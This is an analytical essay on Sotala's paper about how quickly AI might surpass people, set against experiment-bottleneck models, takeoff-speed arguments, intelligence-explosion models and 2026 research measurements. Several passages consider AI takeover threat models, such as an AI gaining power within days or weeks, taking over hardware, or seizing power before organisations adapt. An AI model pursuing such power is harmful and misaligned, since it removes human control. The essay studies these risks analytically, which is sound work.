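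AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from records of human games and from games against itself, not from long experience against human opponents. Professionals watching the match described some of its moves as creative and new. Unlike a person, an AI can study many games in parallel.

Go has exact rules, so a computer can simulate it perfectly. As Sotala points out, an AI cannot do the same with people, because a simulation built on its existing beliefs about human behaviour would only repeat any mistakes in them. It needs outside data to check its predictions. He thinks it could find this data in videos, forums, mailing lists and blogs, and in published work by psychologists and sociologists. The main constraint would be the time it takes to find, download and process the material.

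Benthall leaves open how hard it is to get data, because that depends on the AI's surroundings. In many fields people have already collected the data, which answers part of Benthall's objection. But records are less useful for learning to act than for learning to predict. A chess student can play out a different move from the grandmaster's on a board, whereas a transcript doesn't show how someone would have replied to a different remark. An AI could learn a lot from millions of similar conversations, but it would still have to guess how people would react to something new.

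Sotala writes that an AI could also master mathematics and software security largely without outside contact, but he expects physics to require new experiments.

Sotala argued that much of solving mathematical problems consists of knowing many methods and results and recognising when one applies, and that a system might learn this from a large library of worked proofs. Theorem provers, programs that check or construct formal proofs, could often determine which steps were valid but not which were worth taking. He suggested pairing them with a learning system trained to pick out promising steps.

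### How much data machines need

Machines that can learn from records do not necessarily need fewer examples than people. Sotala thought AI might both absorb vast datasets and learn from "superhumanly small amounts of data". Today's language models do the first but not the second, at least during training. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about 7 billion words in 80 years, while large language models train on trillions. AlphaGo likewise played far more games against itself than any person could play in a lifetime.

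The comparison makes machines look slightly less efficient than they are, because people also learn from sight, sound and touch, and are born with brains that evolution has shaped. A trained model can also often learn a new task from a few examples, but only after training on far more text than any person reads. So far machines have made up for needing more data by processing it very quickly, which works only where the data already exists or a computer can generate it.

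### The time that experiments take

Other fields require experiments, and Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that these limit how much intelligence can speed up research. Luuk models research as a series of tests in which an agent picks a hypothesis, tests it, and moves on to the next. A more intelligent agent picks better hypotheses, but each test takes just as long.

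Let $\beta$, between 0 and 1, be the agent's intelligence, and let $r$ be the share of available hypotheses that would lead to progress. With probability $\beta$ the agent picks the best hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of picking a productive one is

$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

Luuk gives an ordinary agent a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a superintelligent one 0.9. If half of all hypotheses are productive, the two agents succeed on 55% and 95% of their tests, so the superintelligence is only 1.7 times as fast. If one in a hundred is productive, they succeed on 10.9% and 90.1%, and the superintelligence is 8.3 times as fast. Its advantage never exceeds a factor of 9 (0.9/0.1), however rare productive hypotheses become.

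Luuk then simulated agents working through 100 possible discoveries, some of which depended on earlier ones, and ran each case 100 times. The speedup is how much sooner the superintelligent agent finished than the ordinary one.

| Setting | Time per test | Knowledge at the start | Useless hypotheses per real one | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 1 | 70% | 0 | 1.8 |
| Harder problem | 1 | 70% | 3 | 7.5 |
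| Digital field | 1 | 10% | 9 | 8.6 |
| Digital field where some steps need authorisation | 1 | 10% | 9 | 2.8 |
| Physical field | 100 | 10% | 9 | 8.9 |

The speedup is largest in the physical field, but progress there is still slow. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis took 902 units of time there, compared with 9.4 in the digital field. Luuk concludes that a superintelligence would waste far less time than people do, but would still have to wait for the experiments that matter.

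The ceiling of 9 is less informative than it looks, because it follows directly from the two values of $\beta$, and nobody has measured either. When Luuk gave the weaker agent a $\beta$ of 0.009, the ceiling rose to 100 and the simulated speedup reached 55. The model also assumes a fixed time per test, but a cleverer scientist may design an experiment that answers several questions at once, find a quicker one, or run many in parallel. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone and does not describe real AI systems. The model's more robust lesson is that better guesses about what to test cannot shorten a necessary experiment.

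Sotala and Luuk largely agree on which fields allow fast learning. Luuk accepts that trial and error can run at computer speed in digital fields and calls mathematics the "uncontroversial exception" to the need for experiments. In physics, experiments can lag theory by decades, as with the Higgs boson, which theorists predicted in 1964 and experimenters detected only in 2012.

Sotala and Luuk disagree about how powerful an AI could become through the fields where learning is fast. Sotala suggests that it "might find sufficient sources of capability from those alone". Luuk objects that a theorem gives no control over the physical world until someone builds it into a working system, and that even digital systems can require independent approval for important actions. Luuk concedes that where such approval isn't required, an AI could gain power quickly without physical experiments.

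## The paper's conclusion on speed, compared with later views and measured progress

An AI that gained power through the fields where learning is fast might take weeks or many years to do it. Sotala's early draft and revised manuscript use nearly the same evidence on this question but reach different conclusions.

| | Early draft | Revised manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| How far AI could surpass people | The limits of prediction hardly restrict it in practice | A "reasonable chance" that it substantially outperforms people in many fields |
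| Minimum time needed | No practical lower bound | No claim |
| Timescale | Takeover within "days or weeks" remains plausible | None given |
| What the speed depends on | Not specified | How soon better algorithms and hardware arrive |

In the draft, Sotala recognises only trivial lower bounds on how long AI would take to become superhuman, such as that it could not happen "literally instantly". But failing to find a minimum time does not make a short time likely. In the revised manuscript, he replaces this claim with a conditional one, that progress could be very fast if AI mainly needed larger simulations and more streams of attention, "rather than requiring any genuinely new ideas" beyond those that had already brought it to roughly human level.

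Sotala made other changes in the same direction. In the draft, he noted that the versions of AlphaGo had trained for perhaps a year in total, whereas Lee Sedol had been a professional since 1995, and wrote that a "twenty-fold advantage in learning speed" could matter a great deal. He left this comparison out of the revision. It was based on calendar years, and AlphaGo needed far more games than Lee did. The draft also gave a "strong reason" to expect AI to develop roughly human-like mental representations. In the revision, Sotala stressed that existing systems have much more limited models than people do, and he expected the models of future systems to differ from human representations in various ways.

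One edit instead made a claim more confident. Sotala wrote in the draft that advances in software through mostly theoretical research "might be doable", and in the revision that such advances in algorithms "seem doable". Sotala thanks two anonymous reviewers in the revised manuscript but does not say which changes they prompted.

### The route through better algorithms

Both versions describe the same way for progress to speed up.

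1. An AI learns mathematics, programming and theoretical computer science, largely from existing material.
2. It uses these skills to write better algorithms, which get more out of the hardware it already has.
3. It runs larger simulations, with more variables.
4. Its predictions improve, and so does its ability to achieve things in the world.

The start of this route looks far more realistic now than it did in 2017, when Sotala could point only to preliminary work on a neural theorem prover. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

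The step from mathematics to better AI is harder to judge. Mathematical skill helps most when someone can derive an improvement on paper, but machine-learning researchers usually test an idea by training a system and measuring the result. That takes computing power and time, and as Luuk's model of research illustrates, making better guesses does not shorten the tests that are still needed. The last step relies on the forecasting tournament, which gives little evidence of how much very large simulations would help.

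The scaling condition also leaves out how long scaling takes. An AI that needs no new ideas might still improve slowly because its developers have to wait for chips and power stations. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, reported that the computing power available for AI had recently been doubling every three to four months. Even at that exceptional pace, a tenfold increase takes 10 to 13 months. A takeoff within weeks would therefore require either large software gains on existing hardware or a large stock of hardware the AI could take over.

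Sotala offers no growth model that would turn these considerations into a timescale, and he assigns them no probabilities. His statement that a rapid rise "cannot be ruled out" would be true whether its probability were 2% or 60%, though these would call for very different preparations.

Sotala also calls the influence of other AI systems an important question, but one outside the scope of the article. If people can build a general AI, they will already have many sophisticated specialised ones. Some of these could detect a general AI and respond to it. Others, such as tools for profiling and manipulating people, might already be in wide use, so a new general AI would gain less from having them.

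### Later arguments about takeoff

Everitt and colleagues cite Sotala's paper in their 2018 survey of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They use it to answer an objection from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who argues that faster computers need not become smarter than people, just as a dog will never beat a decent human chess player however fast it thinks. Everitt and colleagues reply that powerful mental representations may let an AI quickly surpass people in the quality of its thinking as well as its speed.

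This use of the paper is fair, but it overstates the disagreement between Walsh and Sotala. Walsh argues that speed alone is not enough, and Sotala similarly writes that more memory chips would not enlarge a simulated brain's working memory. The survey is also not a fully independent endorsement, since its authors thank Sotala for comments. They conclude that there is little consensus on what will follow AGI, but they call it a "distinct possibility" that AGI will arrive within a few decades and quickly overtake people. They also cite a 2018 work by Sotala for the point that AGI could cause serious harm without any runaway growth, for example through social manipulation, new types of warfare or shifts in power.

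In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers what other AI would exist and argues that takeoff will probably be gradual but still very fast by historical standards. He calls takeoff "slow" if the world economy completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes 19% growth a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would transform the world.

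His main reason is that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one. With many developers competing, people will already be using that system when the better one arrives, and the world will have had time to change. If so, an AI that reached superintelligence would face rivals and defences almost as capable as itself.

Christiano also answers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which Sotala uses to argue that limited improvements could bring drastic gains. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology, so human abilities could leap ahead once natural selection began to favour such skills. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they are less likely to miss such a large gain. This weakens the comparison as evidence for a sudden jump but does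 not rule one out, since developers may still overlook an important idea. Sotala treats the need for new ideas as a source of delay, but finding a single missing idea could also cause a jump.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth in AI's intelligence would keep accelerating. He gives several arguments against the singularity hypothesis, the view that self-improving AI will set off accelerating growth that takes its intelligence far beyond that of humans.

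- **Ideas get harder to find.** Researchers make the easier discoveries first, so each further improvement tends to take more work.
- **Bottlenecks slow the whole process.** If progress needs several things at once, such as better software and more chips, the slowest of them sets the pace.
- **Hardware brings diminishing returns.** In tasks such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has typically produced only steady gains in performance.

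These are good reasons not to assume that growth will accelerate indefinitely, but Sotala's conclusion is more modest than the one Thorstad attacks. An AI could become substantially better than people in many fields quite quickly and then improve more slowly. Thorstad's reasons would count against this possibility only if returns fell sharply near the human level.

### A model of the feedback from AI research

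Eth and Davidson (2025) supply part of the growth model that Sotala's paper lacks. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, they consider what would happen if AI did all the work of improving AI software while hardware stayed fixed. Better software would allow more or better AI researchers to run on the same chips, and they would improve the software further, but improvements would also become harder to find.

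The outcome depends on a number, $r$, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose, as a simplification, that software twice as efficient does twice as much research on the same chips. If $T_n$ is the time the $n$th doubling of efficiency takes, then

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = 2^{(1-r)/r}$$

| $r$ | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
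|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter |
| 2 | 29% shorter |

Progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If $r$ is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, the fifth would still take nearly four months, so acceleration alone does not imply a takeoff within days.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), also at Forethought, put $r$ at about 1.2 in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, with a range wide enough to include both acceleration and slowdown. They guessed that there was about a 60% chance that the feedback would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These figures rest heavily on judgement, because nobody has yet observed AI doing all of this research. A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow the process.

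Forethought's model makes Sotala's distinction between scaling and new ideas less decisive. People find new ideas slowly, but in this model AI finds them. The pace then depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find compared with how quickly the AI doing the research improves. Sotala's own route, in which AI writes better algorithms, supports the same conclusion.

### Sotala's later doubts about scaling

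In 2025, Sotala questioned whether large language models could even reach the human level. His *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* described simple tasks at which the models failed. He took these failures as strong evidence that the models would not lead to AGI without new breakthroughs.

One task was a sliding puzzle with six pieces on a three-by-three grid. Sotala asked five models for the smallest number of moves from one arrangement to another. Claude 3.7 lost track of pieces and moved one onto an occupied square, while DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 each made an illegal diagonal move. GPT-4.5 also gave 30 moves as the minimum, but the correct answer is 15, which is also the sum of the distances the pieces have to travel. Yet when Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm,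 then wrote and ran code that found the 15-move solution.

Other failures came from writing fiction with Claude. A character left her jacket in a closet with an item in its pocket, and later in the scene touched the item as if she were still wearing the jacket. In another story, two federal agents posed as health and safety inspectors to get into a hospital, though they could have used their law-enforcement powers. Sotala suspected the models were applying stereotyped patterns without checking whether the patterns fitted the situation. In the terms of his 2017 paper, they recognised a familiar type of situation but did not simulate it well enough to detect when something was wrong.

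*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* does not contradict the earlier paper, because its 2025 argument is about progress towards roughly human-level AI and the scaling condition is about progress after that. But if language models need a breakthrough to reach that level, we can be less confident that more scale would be enough afterwards.

Sotala expected developers to be able to train away these particular failures, and said in advance that success on the same tasks would not change his mind. He was worried because the models' existing training had not generalised to such easy problems. This concern is reasonable, but it limits the evidence, since only new and equally simple failures could show that it still applies to newer models. Readers soon reported that two newer OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini-high, had found the 15-move answer.

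Sotala was originally 70% confident that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, would not overcome such failures. He lowered this to 30% at most after an exchange with a commenter about training these models to reason for longer.

*What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes scepticism about short timelines in 2025, followed by many experts in early 2026 suddenly predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. Such swings are a reason to look at measurements as well as opinions.

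### What measurements from 2026 show

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains is how much AI is speeding up AI research. They also urge independent testing of influential takeoff models, with the kind of scrutiny climate models receive. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

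OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) bears on this indicator. It estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

Sarma and colleagues list AI substantially automating more than half of AI research as one of the signs that should make planners reconsider longer timelines. OpenAI's 46% measures success on tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to hand over, so it isn't directly comparable to that threshold. Even if agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go about 1.9 times as fast (1/0.54). The figures show that agents are becoming useful researchers, but not whether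 the resulting progress comes from scaling up known methods or from new ideas.

The other measurement is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the initial stage of its training. A lower loss is better. OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on its own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

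Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each doubling of computing power lowers the loss by less than the one before. The acceleration therefore needs an explanation, such as much faster growth in computing power, better training data or better algorithms. Researchers cannot distinguish these causes from a record of loss over time. They would have to train models with old and new methods on the same amount of computing power and compare the results. Even if better algorithms were responsible, they might be refinements of known methods rather than the genuinely new ideas in Sotala's condition.

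The loss is clearly related to Sotala's account of intelligence as prediction, but predicting code is not the same as predicting which action will achieve a goal. A sevenfold faster fall in loss also does not mean that intelligence is growing seven times faster, because, as Walsh's objection about measurement points out, growth that looks exponential on one scale can look steady on another. METR found an acceleration lasting less than a year. This makes rapid progress over months easier to believe, but it is not evidence that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks.

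Faster progress in AI also need not change the world equally fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. Their argument applies most directly to AI that people choose to adopt. It is less reassuring about the takeover scenarios in Sotala's early draft, because an AI trying to seize power would not wait for organisations to adapt.

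The three researchers also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. This fits the research on expertise that Sotala relied on, in which skill develops where feedback is quick and clear. It also matters for the feedback loop in AI research, because a computer can often check whether code runs faster, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing.
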